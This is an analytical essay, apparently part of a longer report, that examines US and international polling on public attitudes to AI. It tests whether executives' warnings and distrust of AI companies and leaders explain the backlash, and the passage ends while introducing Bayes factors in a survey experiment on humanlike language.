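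Millions of people also first tried ChatGPT during these months, which complicates the test. The market-research company Ipsos saw a similar jump abroad. Across the countries it surveyed, the share of people who said AI products made them nervous rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Ipsos (2026) attributes the jump to ChatGPT, but the warnings also made news around the world, so either could explain it.

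The following year is more informative. Bentley and Gallup finished their 2023 survey on 15 May, after the pause letter and Hinton's departure but two weeks before the extinction statement, in which some of the most powerful people in the industry told the public that AI might kill everyone. By the next spring, the share of people who thought AI did more harm than good had fallen by 9 points, a change much too large to be chance. This fits poorly with Krugman's claim that people fear AI partly because its sellers told them to.

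Someone who agrees with Krugman could reply that fear peaked in the summer of 2023 and had faded by spring, which a yearly survey would miss. Pew's high reading in August 2023 fits that account, but its reading a year later doesn't, because concern had fallen by only one point. Perhaps people stayed uneasy about AI while noticing that it had not yet done them much harm. Neither poll shows opinion getting worse in the two years after the extinction statement. If the fear did wear off within a year, it can't be the main reason for a backlash in 2026.

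The warnings about jobs came later and may have mattered more. Amodei made his forecast about entry-level office work on 28 May 2025. Less than three weeks later, Pew surveyed Americans and found 50% mainly concerned, slightly fewer than the year before. Morning Consult surveys people every day, which helps to date what happened next. It tracks net trust, the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. For ten leading AI brands, average net trust rose from about 6 points in January 2025 to 12 in October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. Trust in brands is not the same as approval of AI, but it kept rising for more than four months after Amodei's forecast.

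Laughlin notes that the decline began amid news of layoffs that technology companies attributed to AI, mental-health and privacy incidents involving chatbots, and the spread of deepfakes. This timing suggests that events contributed more to the decline than forecasts did, but it is not decisive, because a forecast may need months of repetition before most people hear it. The layoff news is also partly messaging, since an employer's claim that AI caused the layoffs may be false.

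Americans' enthusiasm for AI has fallen more clearly than their fear of it has grown. In Ipsos's surveys, the share of Americans who say AI products make them nervous has been 63% or 64% every year since 2023, while the share who say AI products excite them fell by 5 points in the latest year, to 33%. In Pew's surveys, the share who are more excited than concerned about AI has halved since 2021, from 18% to 9%. These changes look more like disappointment than alarm, although a growing number of people in the Gallup and Quinnipiac polls expect AI to cause harm, which is evidence of alarm.

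Polls from autumn 2026 show little sign that opposition has eased since Amodei and Altman softened their forecasts about jobs. Quinnipiac University Poll's September edition of *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, and in October 57% called AI bad for society. But a few months is a short time for a softer tone to change opinion, which might have been worse without it.

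Yearly polls are poorly suited to showing why opinion changed. Bentley and Gallup have four readings, and the three intervals between them each contain dozens of speeches, product launches and layoffs, so almost any explanation will fit. Comparing a monthly poll with a monthly count of alarming news stories would be a stronger test than either alone. Huang's claim that 90% of messages about AI are pessimistic, even if accurate, is a single figure and can't show whether coverage became more negative before opinion did. The monthly count would also need to separate predictions from reports of things that had happened, because bad news tends to follow bad events.

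### Young adults and political parties

Pew's national figure has hardly changed since 2023, but only because age groups have moved in opposite directions. The share who were mainly concerned about AI rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Changes this large are unlikely to be due to chance, even within single age groups. The decline among the older group is less certain than the rise among young adults, because Gallup found that negative views rose in every age group between 2025 and 2026.

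If one national message were driving opinion, young and middle-aged people should have moved in roughly the same direction. They may hear different messages because they get their news from different places, or they may hear the same message and have different reasons to care. A forecast that entry-level jobs will disappear matters more to someone looking for a first job than to someone nearing retirement. The split therefore suggests that people are thinking about how AI will affect them, but we can't tell from it whether they learned this from a job search or from Amodei.

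Opinion of AI has worsened fastest among young adults, but older adults are more negative on some questions. In February, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. But in Pew's June survey, people over 65 were the most likely to be mainly concerned about AI, at 59%. Quinnipiac found Generation Z slightly less likely than baby boomers to be "very concerned". In Morning Consult's survey, baby boomers were much more pessimistic than millennials about AI's effects on privacy and democracy.

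Democrats have replaced Republicans as the party more concerned about AI. Republicans had been more concerned since 2021, but by June 2025 the two parties were level, at 50% and 51%, according to Pew's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). In Quinnipiac's poll of March 2026, 49% of Democrats were very concerned, compared with 28% of Republicans. Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI changed even more. Gottfried and colleagues found that between 2024 and 2026 the share with little or no confidence fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats.

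The obvious explanation is Donald Trump's return to the presidency between those two surveys, since AI didn't suddenly become more dangerous for Democrats and safer for Republicans. The shift is good evidence that people judge AI partly by who is associated with it, though here that means politicians at least as much as promoters. Pew's overall figure was almost the same in 2025 as in 2023, so in those years politics seems to have changed who was worried more than how many people were.

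### More users but no more approval

In February 2026, 49% of American adults used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. Gottfried and colleagues caution that the question changed slightly in between, but the rise is too large for that to explain. The share who use ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44%. If using AI made people view it more favorably, this growth should have improved public opinion of it.

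Regular users like AI better than other people do. In YouGov's March poll, 39% of them expected mainly positive effects on society and 26% mainly negative ones. Among people who had used AI but did not use it regularly, 14% were positive and 51% negative, and among those who had never used it about 60% were negative. The difference would exist even if using AI changed nobody's mind, because people who already like a technology use it more, and people who dislike it give up or never start. The poll therefore doesn't show that people would like AI better if they tried it more.

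YouGov's figures also show how many critics have tried AI. Regular users made up 22% of the sample and occasional users 43%. Multiplying each group's size by its share of negative answers gives:

0.22 × 26% + 0.43 × 51% ≈ 28%

About 28% of all Americans have used AI and expect it to do mainly harm. YouGov found that 47% expected harm in total, so about three in five of them had used AI, and most of them cannot be ignorant of the product.

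Opinion may have stagnated as use rose because the newest users are less keen than the early ones. Someone who tried ChatGPT in 2023 was probably curious, while someone who began in 2026 may have been told to by a manager. Another possible explanation is that people who benefit from AI themselves can still expect it to harm society. Gottfried and colleagues found that 30% of adults thought chatbots helped their productivity and only 5% thought chatbots hurt it. Yet 40% expected AI to affect society negatively and only 16% positively. The gap was narrower for its effect on themselves, which 31% expected to be negative and 23% positive. Morning Consult found the same pattern, with Americans expecting AI to improve healthcare and their daily lives but damage privacy and democracy.

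This is a problem for Schmidt and Altman's idea that the industry has failed to explain the benefits, because many users have discovered the benefits for themselves and are worried about something else. It is also a problem for Patel's view that people are reacting to their own experience of the products, because few users report that chatbots make them less productive or less well informed. Their experience may still matter in other ways, such as when they come across slop or deepfakes that somebody else made.

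AI experts are much more optimistic than the American public about AI's effects on work and medical care. In 2024 Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts drawn from authors and speakers at AI conferences. In Stanford HAI's comparison of the answers, 73% of experts and 23% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years. For medical care the figures were 84% and 44%. Few in either group expected a positive effect on elections (11% of experts and 9% of the public).

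The deficit model attributes this gap to experts' greater knowledge, and experts may well see possibilities in medicine that most people haven't heard of. But people who build careers on AI are also more likely to gain from it and to have entered the field because they believed in it. Among the public, knowledge doesn't reliably bring approval. In 2024 Gallup found that people who called themselves more knowledgeable were generally less worried, yet even the "extremely knowledgeable" were more likely to see net harm than net good, by 31% to 22%. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. These are people's own estimates of their knowledge, so they may partly measure confidence.

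### The same products in other countries

In spring 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI. In the median country, 34% were more concerned (Pew Research Center, 2025). The share was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50% each, compared with 19% in India and 16% in South Korea (Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025)). Opinions of ChatGPT vary even more. Morning Consult measured net trust in it at 80 points in Nigeria, 47 in South Korea, 18 in the United States and 3 in Canada.

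Koreans and Canadians use the same ChatGPT, from the same company run by Sam Altman, so neither the product nor Altman can be enough to cause a backlash in every country. Differences between the countries must also matter, and these could be in what people stand to lose from AI or what they hear about it.

The figures below come from Ipsos, which surveyed 23,532 adults in 32 countries in March and April 2026. The last column is from its 2025 survey, as Stanford HAI reports it.

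| Country (%) | AI makes me nervous | AI makes me excited | AI will improve my country's economy | AI will worsen it | I trust my government to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 63 | 79 | 65 | 14 | 65 |
| South Korea | 40 | 74 | 39 | 20 | 46 |
| Japan | 31 | 47 | 24 | 18 | 32 |
| Italy | 45 | 47 | 21 | 32 | 50 |
| Britain | 62 | 29 | 18 | 32 | 39 |
| United States | 64 | 33 | 24 | 40 | 31 |
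| Canada | 67 | 26 | 14 | 38 | 40 |

Indians are almost as nervous as Americans but more than twice as likely to be excited, so nervousness alone is a bad measure of opposition. Country rankings also depend on the question. Italians tied for the most worried in Pew's survey, but in this one they are less nervous than the average across countries.

Income and growth are the usual explanations for the differences between countries. People in a poorer country that is growing quickly may see AI as a way to catch up, while people in a rich one have more to protect. Ipsos makes a similar distinction between countries where people want to change the status quo and countries where they want to keep it. The theory fits India and Canada. It doesn't fit South Korea, where people are excited about AI even though the country is rich, or Japan, which is rich and has grown slowly for decades but is among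 the least nervous countries.

Expected harm to the economy better distinguishes Japan from the United States. In both countries, 24% of people think AI will help the economy, but 40% of Americans think it will hurt the economy, compared with 18% of Japanese. The American figure is the highest of any country surveyed. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* found in 2025 that the countries most excited about AI tended to be those that expected it to benefit their economies. This supports the substantive explanation, although people who like AI for other reasons may also be more willing to believe it will make them richer.

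Trust in government might matter because people have less to fear from companies that the government can restrain. In an Ipsos survey in spring 2025, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI "responsibly", the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with 81% of Singaporeans, the highest. Japan is again the exception, because the Japanese trust their government about as little as Americans do but are half as likely to be nervous. The American figure also varies between polls. Pew found that same spring that 44% of Americans trusted the government to regulate AI "effectively".

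Media control could explain some of the enthusiasm in China, where 83% are excited about AI. The state promotes AI and censors the press, and people may hesitate to criticise official policy to a pollster. Media control can't explain the enthusiasm in South Korea or Brazil, where journalists can criticise AI companies freely. Sampling may affect the results in more countries. Stanford HAI warns that an online survey of workers overrepresented younger, urban and educated people in some emerging economies, and Ipsos also surveys online. Part of the gap between India and Canada may therefore exist because the Indian sample includes too many well-off city dwellers. Sampling doesn't explain the results in Japan and South Korea, where almost everyone is online.

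The best evidence here that promoters' messages influence opinion is the pattern across languages. The seven most nervous countries in Ipsos's 2026 survey were Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the United States, India, Ireland and Britain. English is a main language of public life in all seven, so people there can follow American executives directly. Net trust in ChatGPT averaged about 10 points in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, roughly 30 points below the average elsewhere. Canadians and Australians are at least as wary as Americans, although the companies, and most of the disputes over their data centres, are American. Promoters' warnings about AI may have reached Canada and Australia more than its harms have.

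But Nigerians, whose official language is English, trust ChatGPT more than people in any other country Morning Consult tracks, and Indians come second. The wary English-speaking countries also have many office workers whose jobs AI might affect, and this shared risk may help explain their wariness. Canadians may also have their own reasons for distrusting American companies.

Opinion has also cooled recently outside the English-speaking world. In 17 of the 28 countries that Ipsos surveyed in both 2025 and 2026, people became less likely to think that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. Excitement fell by 8 points in Germany, as much as in Britain. Over roughly the same year, Germans' net trust in ChatGPT rose by more than 4 points, so they seem to have grown less enthusiastic about AI while trusting its best-known product more.

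## What people object to, and how far distrust of AI companies explains it

Asked to describe their worries about AI in their own words, Americans mostly mention jobs, false information and the lack of rules. Few mention AI companies or their executives unless an interviewer brings them up. Yet when a pollster names nine technology executives, most young adults say they distrust every one of them. These findings can both be true partly because many people have a firm opinion of AI but hardly any opinion of the people who sell it.

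### Reasons in people's own words

Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) draws on spoken answers that 1,087 American adults recorded in March and April 2026, which a polling firm transcribed and sorted. They were first asked how they felt about AI, and the largest group, 33%, was concerned but had mixed feelings. The most common worries were the lack of regulation, job losses, and the damage that misinformation and deepfakes do to the truth. A few people remarked, unprompted, that even the builders of AI don't seem to feel in control of it.

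"A few" is vague, but it suggests that promoters are not the first thing on most people's minds. The next question was whether people had strong feelings about any of six named companies. Most had little to say, because they didn't know enough to tell the companies apart. Those with opinions talked about ethics, privacy, surveillance and profit. The most negative remarks were about xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and police.

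In April, YouGov had a chatbot interview 1,184 adults about what they would say to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies. Software sorted the conversations into 13 themes. The most common was AI's everyday usefulness, which 63% mentioned, followed by the accuracy and bias of information. Corporate responsibility and trust came up in 32% of conversations, jobs in 29%, privacy in 21% and the environment in 12%. The opening question asked participants to imagine talking to AI's promoters, so the 32% doesn't measure how often people think of them unprompted. Even with that prompt, about two-thirds never discussed the companies' motives or honesty. The participants had all agreed to chat with an AI about AI, so they probably liked it more than most Americans do.

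The reasons people give for their opinions don't always match the causes. Someone who turned against AI after finding an executive smug on television may tell a pollster about unemployment, because it sounds like a better reason. An illustrator who has lost clients may complain about billionaires instead. Neither is lying, since people often can't tell what changed their minds.

People may also repeat what executives have told them. Slingshot's question about jobs began by quoting an AI executive's forecast that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. In reply, 48% expressed fear of AI replacing workers or firm opposition to it. One 79-year-old woman repeated the forecast almost word for word before adding, "I don't think that robots buy consumer goods". Her answer doesn't show whether she had worried about this before the survey.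 A 38-year-old woman evidently had, because she said that AI was already taking paid work "right this minute".

Repetition doesn't explain the whole pattern, however. Executives' best-known warnings have been about jobs and human extinction. Jobs are near the top of most lists of complaints, but extinction isn't. Only 20% of the people YouGov interviewed discussed AI's long-term threat to humanity, far fewer than discussed its usefulness. People also worry a great deal about false information and privacy, although no executive is famous for warning about either. If the public were mainly repeating Altman and Amodei, it would talk more about extinction and less about deepfakes.

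### Reasons chosen from a list

Poll answers are easier to count when people choose from a list, but the pollster decides what is on it. In May 2026, Morning Consult showed 1,048 adults a list of 16 criticisms of American AI companies and asked which they agreed with. Laughlin reports the share who agreed with each. The table groups the criticisms by the kind of cause they point to, though some would fit in more than one row.

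| Kind of complaint | Criticisms and the share who agreed (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Effects | Misinformation 39, jobs 38, harm to art and entertainment 32, unhealthy relationships with AI 31, mass surveillance 30, waste of electricity and water 29, harm to the economy 20, end of civilisation 20 | 30 |
| Conduct | Downplaying risks 33, misusing personal data 33, training on data without clear consent 32, moving too fast 31, putting profit before the public good 31, having too much influence 30, forcing products on consumers 23 | 30 |
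| Messenger | Run by untrustworthy people 28 | 28 |

People agreed with complaints about companies' conduct as often as with complaints about AI's effects. This counts against both the view that the backlash is only about the technology and the view that the industry's choice of words is to blame. The complaint about untrustworthy leaders ranked 13th of the 16, but with about 1,000 respondents, the gap between 28% and 31% could be due to chance. The question was also about companies, so it invited complaints about their conduct.

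From a list of positive statements in the same survey, only 12% of Americans agreed that the leaders of AI companies are generally credible and trustworthy. Such figures are easy to misread, because the other 88% don't necessarily distrust those leaders. In the same survey, 28% said the companies are run by untrustworthy people, so at least 60% chose neither statement. Many of them may not know whether the leaders are trustworthy.

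The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, asks a nationally representative panel of Americans how AI will affect different areas of life, without mentioning companies. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in June and July 2026, 69% of 1,320 adults expected AI to harm privacy over the next ten years. The figures were 61% for children's safety online, 58% for jobs and 51% for the accuracy of news and information. Few of these people dislike everything about AI. In the previous round, in February and March, 57% expected it to benefit medical research and only 16% expected harm.

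Heavy users of AI were about as likely to expect harm to jobs (57%) and privacy (69%) as people who had not used it in the past month (58% and 68%). But they were much less likely to be negative about AI's effect on the country as a whole (29% against 54%).

Opposition to data centres can also grow without people becoming more pessimistic about AI. Between the two Annenberg surveys, opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

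Some young people complain that AI is harming their minds. Brookings' *Policy, not PR, will determine Gen Z's trust in AI* cites a survey in which 46% of Generation Z workers said AI was making them "dumber", compared with 39% of all workers. They may be wrong, since the scientific evidence is at an early stage, but their complaint is about the effects of using AI, regardless of which company sells it.

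### How much people trust AI companies and executives

The broadcaster CNBC and Generation Lab, a firm that surveys young people, asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 which of nine executives they trusted "to act responsibly on AI". *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 81% distrusted Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, 71% distrusted Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, 70% distrusted Musk and 69% distrusted Altman. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35%. Only 24% trusted Amodei, fewer than trusted Altman or Musk, according to TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026).

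Many people who distrusted Altman didn't expect AI to damage their own careers. In the same poll, 69% distrusted him and 45% expected such damage, so at least 24% of the sample distrusted him without expecting it. They might still have feared for their privacy or for other people's jobs.

The most recent Gallup and Bentley survey found that 27% of adults trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. But the question was about businesses in general, including banks, shops and the respondent's own employer. Someone might distrust an employer that uses AI to read job applications and have no opinion of the company that made the software.

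Low trust in AI companies partly reflects low trust in institutions generally. On Morning Consult's measure of net trust to use AI responsibly, AI companies scored −14, better than news organisations (−22) and the federal government (−28). Distrust of AI companies is also concentrated among people with less money to fall back on if they lose a job. Net trust was +11 among people with household incomes above $100,000 and −22 among those with household incomes below $50,000.

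Morning Consult also ranks 198 product categories by the share of people who distrust a typical brand, among those who have heard of it. AI ranks tenth, at 25.5%, almost level with social media, at 25.4%. Tobacco ranks first, at 32.2%. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* finds that most Britons also have a negative opinion of AI firms, though they dislike tobacco and gambling firms far more. The similar scores for AI and social media fit Branch's argument that AI companies inherited the mistrust social networks had earned, but people can distrust two industries equally for different reasons.

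Distrust also extends to scientists, many of whom have nothing to sell. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* reports that Americans rated AI scientists below climate scientists and scientists in general on qualities such as credibility, prudence and lack of bias. The main reason was that they thought AI science was having unintended consequences. The ratings did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025, even as AI became more familiar. Because a low score for prudence partly reflects people's views of what the scientists' work does, finding that such scores "explain" opposition to AI would show little more than that people who expect harm from AI oppose it.

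### Distrusting people one has never heard of

Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 2,000 American adults. In it, 31% said they weren't familiar with Altman, 24% had neither a favourable nor an unfavourable opinion of him, 28% viewed him unfavourably and 18% viewed him favourably. Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, got similar results in January with a single option for people who didn't know or had no opinion.

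| Poll on Altman (%) | Positive | Negative | No opinion, neutral or unfamiliar | Negative among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Oversight, January 2026 | 26 | 30 | 44 | 53 |
| Verasight, April 2026 | 18 | 28 | 55 | 61 |
| CNBC and Generation Lab, August 2026, ages 18–34 | 31 | 69 | none reported | 69 |

Altman's negative rating more than doubles between the second row and the third, but most of the difference disappears in the last column. In CNBC's published figures, the shares who trust and distrust Altman add up to exactly 100%, as they do for Musk, Zuckerberg and Karp. Either the poll didn't offer "don't know" as an answer or the published percentages exclude the people who chose it. If young adults had to choose, some who had never heard of an executive probably said they didn't trust him.

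Amodei's score is some evidence that this happened. He scored below Musk among young adults, even though Slingshot's respondents had praised Anthropic and made some of their harshest remarks about xAI. In Morning Consult's tracking, 73% of adults had no opinion of Anthropic. But obscurity can't be the whole explanation, because Nadella scored best and he isn't especially famous.

Pollsters can avoid the problem by asking about executives as a group. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a question from November, refers to "the leaders of major AI companies". Respondents can answer it without recognising a name, but they decide for themselves which leaders to picture, and someone thinking of Musk may answer differently from someone thinking of Nadella.

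OpenAI's ratings are better than Altman's. Morning Consult found that 32% of adults trusted the company to do the right thing at least to some extent, 23% did not, and 44% had no opinion. Given these figures, the backlash seems unlikely to be mainly a reaction to OpenAI. People could still distrust AI companies in general, even if they have no opinion of OpenAI.

### How much dislike of one man could explain

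These figures can set a limit on how much of the concern about AI could possibly come from dislike of Altman. Let *C* be the share of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI, and *U* the share who view Altman unfavourably. The two groups can't overlap by more than *U*, so the share of adults who are concerned about AI but don't view Altman unfavourably must be at least:

*C* − *U*

In Pew's June survey, 52% of adults were concerned about AI, and in Verasight's April survey, 28% disliked Altman. Therefore, at least 24% of adults, or 46% of those concerned about AI, are concerned without disliking Altman.

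The true figure is almost certainly higher, because 46% assumes that everyone who dislikes Altman is also concerned about AI. If the two opinions were unrelated, 72% of the concerned would be people who don't dislike him, the same share as among all adults. People who dislike Altman are probably more likely than others to be concerned, so the real answer should lie between 46% and 72%. Some of the concerned people who do dislike him will have disliked AI first, so he need not be the cause of their concern.

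Combining two polls adds uncertainty because they used different panels and took place two months apart. Chance alone could also shift the 24 points by about 3 either way. Using Tech Oversight's 30% instead of Verasight's 28% lowers the minimum from 46% to 42%. A greater risk is that the calculation takes neutral answers at face value. If all of the 24% who said "neither" secretly disliked Altman, his unfavourable share would be 52% and the calculation would no longer rule anything out, though that is unlikely.

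The calculation doesn't help with Musk. A majority of Slingshot's respondents did not trust him to manage the risks of AI. If just over half of all adults feel that way, the minimum share who are concerned about AI but don't distrust him is at most 52 − 50 = 2 points, or 4% of the concerned. Among young adults the minimum is zero, because 55% of those under 30 are mainly concerned about AI and 70% of those aged 18 to 34 distrust Musk, so everyone who is concerned could also distrust him. The minimum for young adults is also zero for Altman if we use the same poll's forced-choice question, in which 69% distrusted him.

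A minimum of zero means only that so many people distrust Musk that nearly every worried person could be among them. It does not show that distrust of him explains all the concern. Many people also dislike Musk for reasons unrelated to AI, such as his politics.

Promoters' messages can affect people who have never heard of Altman, since they may still have read a headline about AI eliminating half of entry-level jobs. Only a survey experiment could separate the effect of Altman's words from the effect of his name.

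### Perceived risk and trust in seven countries

In December 2025 the Swedish political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They asked people how far they agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.3. They then examined which kinds of people agreed most, comparing respondents who were alike in country, age, gender, education, income, occupation, political ideology and trust in government.

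People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity supported regulation clearly more strongly than those who saw the reverse. Support differed little between people with high and low trust in technology firms. The first column gives the difference in points on the seven-point scale, and the second gives the result when the analysis counts only whether people agreed at all. Standard errors, which measure uncertainty due to chance, are in brackets.

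| High compared with low | Difference in support, in points | Agrees or not (logit coefficient) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk of AI | 0.634 (0.074) | 0.528 (0.123) |
| Factual knowledge of AI | 0.257 (0.047) | 0.515 (0.114) |
| Trust in technology firms | 0.133 (0.080) | 0.262 (0.116) |

The 95% range, about two standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from 0.49 to 0.78 points for perceived risk and from −0.02 to 0.29 for trust. The range for trust includes zero, so that difference could be due to chance. In the second version, people who trusted technology firms had about 30% higher odds of wanting AI regulated. This association is statistically significant, though one might expect it to run in the opposite direction.

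If dislike of AI's promoters were driving opposition, people who distrust the companies should be more hostile to AI than others who see the same level of risk. Lundgren and Tallberg made a similar comparison and found no such pattern, but they measured support for regulation, which is different from opposition to AI. Support was highest in China, at 5.6, where enthusiasm for AI is also very high, and it was stronger among people who knew more about AI. Someone who trusts Google may also support regulation because they think sensible rules would help Google make better products.

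There are other reasons for caution. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and they pooled seven countries, so a link between distrust and support for regulation in the United States could disappear in the average. The order of the questions may also have mattered, because answers given close together tend to be more alike. People rated AI's risks and the need for regulation in the same short block at the start, but answered the question about technology firms much later, after comparing nine pairs of policies.

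Holding perceived risk constant also leaves out one way distrust could lead people to support regulation. Suppose a woman distrusts Meta because of what Facebook did, concludes that Meta's AI will be dangerous, and therefore wants it regulated. Her distrust is the original cause, but the analysis counts this as an effect of perceived risk. The small coefficient for trust shows that distrust adds little among people who perceive the same level of risk, but distrust may have shaped how much risk they perceive.

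### Whether distrust comes first

Researchers met the same difficulty with genetically modified (GM) food. Britons who distrusted the authorities regulating it were less willing to accept it, and many experts inferred that regulators should try to win trust. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon's *Trust in Risk Regulation* (2005) used three sets of British survey data to test whether trust caused people's acceptance of GM food or resulted from it.

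They compared two accounts. In one, people who trust the regulators come to believe that GM food is safe and useful, and so accept it. In the other, people have a general feeling for or against GM food, which influences everything else they say about it, including whether it is risky and whether its regulators deserve trust.

If trust works by changing beliefs about risks and benefits, then people with the same beliefs should accept GM food at similar rates whether or not they trust the regulators. If a general feeling about GM food comes first, then people who accept it equally should rate its risks similarly whether or not they trust the regulators. Poortinga and Pidgeon found that the second account fitted better, and concluded that trust was an expression of whether people accepted GM food rather than what determined it.

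If attitudes to AI are similar, polls that link distrust with opposition greatly exaggerate what a trusted spokesman could achieve. Someone who dislikes AI would distrust the next spokesman too, because the distrust comes from the dislike. But the GM study also weakens the rival interpretation of Lundgren and Tallberg's results. Perceived risk may itself express a general feeling, and people who dislike AI may say for that reason both that it is risky and that it needs rules. If so, the large coefficient for risk doesn't prove that beliefs about specific harms make people want regulation.

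The comparison with GM food is imperfect. Poortinga and Pidgeon studied trust in the regulation of risk, while the AI dispute is about companies. They also questioned each person only once, so their result favours one account without proving it. Finally, many people use chatbots every week and can judge the product for themselves, whereas British shoppers could rarely taste the difference between GM and other food.

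American trends don't show whether distrust came before the other objections either. Among adults under 30, trust in businesses' use of AI fell by 10 points in the year to 2026, while the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose by 11 points and the share who expected it to reduce the number of jobs rose by 13. A bad year for young job-seekers could have caused all three changes, or growing distrust could have made young people more pessimistic about AI's effects. Annenberg's panel would be well suited to finding out, because 1,241 people answered both of its 2026 surveys, but its questions on AI covered jobs, privacy and data centres, not trust in the companies.

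### Distrust of incentives

One person may distrust OpenAI because he finds its chief executive, Sam Altman, evasive, while another believes that any company with investors to repay will release products before they are safe, whoever runs it. Appointing a more likeable chief executive might change the first person's mind but would give the second no reason to change hers. Her distrust is a substantive objection, much like a fear of losing one's job, because it is a prediction about how companies will use AI, given who controls it and how they make money. A pollster would still record both people as distrusting the company.

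Slingshot's recordings contain many objections of the second kind, which are not about tone. A 75-year-old woman in New Jersey thought many of the companies were trying to do good, but she expected them to cut corners on safety because "profit is their bottom line". A 41-year-old Republican in Colorado complained that companies build things because they can, without asking whether they should. One young woman told YouGov's interviewer that AI companies should have no part in writing the rules for AI, because she did not trust them to make decisions "not influenced by profits".

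The recordings also contain evidence of personal dislike, as people's opinions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, depended less on the product than on what they already thought of Musk. But their feelings about him mattered less once the interviewer told them that Grok had created and shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, many without their consent, and more than 23,000 of children. People across the usual dividing lines reacted, mostly with outrage. A company's conduct could also improve its standing. Democrats and Republicans both praised Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. A 79-year-old woman in Kansas said that this made her more interested in using Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

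A judgement about AI companies' incentives can still be careless. Someone who can't tell Anthropic from Palantir isn't judging what either has done, and may just distrust big business. That distrust may be justified, but it would apply to any large company selling a powerful technology. The judgement is stronger when it is based on something specific to AI, such as how rarely outsiders can check what a company knows about the dangers of its own models.

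An experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg suggests that people care more about what AI rules aim to do than about who writes them, which would be surprising if their main concern were who controls AI. Participants chose between pairs of imaginary regulations that varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write them, and whether they were national or international. Aiming at safety instead of innovation raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by about 12 percentage points. Having governments write it instead of technology firms raised that chance by only 3 points, and made no clear difference for rules about AI at work.

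People therefore seem to care much more about what the rules are for than about who writes them, though the preference for governments may be small for another reason. Americans have even less confidence in the federal government's use of AI than in AI companies', and someone who distrusts both may want strict safety rules without much caring who writes them.

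## Experiments that change the message or the messenger

Experiments can show whether a message, or the person delivering it, changes anyone's opinion of AI, which polls can't. In the experiments run so far, new facts about AI's effects often changed people's answers considerably, while humanlike wording changed them very little. Attributing a text to a scientist or a journalist also made almost no difference. Nobody appears to have published a randomised test with an AI executive as the messenger, though that test would be the most relevant to the dispute.

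### What random assignment adds

If a poll finds that people who have read about AI destroying jobs are more hostile to AI than others, the articles may have made them hostile, or they may have sought out the articles because they were already hostile. A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning who reads the article. Random assignment balances even traits that nobody measured, which the statistical adjustment in Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey cannot account for.

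The effect of the article is then the average answer of those who read it minus the average answer of those who didn't. Studies use different scales, so researchers often divide this difference by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers are spread:

effect = (average with the text − average without it) / standard deviation

If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.45 means about 67% of people who read the text gave a lower answer than the average person who didn't read it. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

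Random assignment makes the groups alike, but the texts they read can still differ in several ways at once. If one text is gloomier, longer and full of examples, an experiment can show that it changed opinions, but not which of these features was responsible.

### The same facts in humanlike language

Promoters and journalists often write about AI as if it were a person who thinks and makes decisions. Critics say this habit exaggerates what the systems can do and feeds fears about jobs. If they are right, plainer language would be an easy way to calm the public.

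Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this on Americans with no background in computing. They took published articles about large language models (the software behind chatbots) and recommendation systems (which choose what people see on sites such as Netflix), and wrote two versions of each. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think", and the other that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages. The researchers excluded people who failed a reading test, leaving 815 participants, 97 of whom had read a different text about AI's dangers.

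The humanlike language made little difference. An ordinary significance test could not have established this, because a test that finds no effect may simply have had too few participants. The researchers therefore calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the answers that people gave:

Bayes factor for an effect = probability of these answers if there is an effect / probability of these answers if there is none

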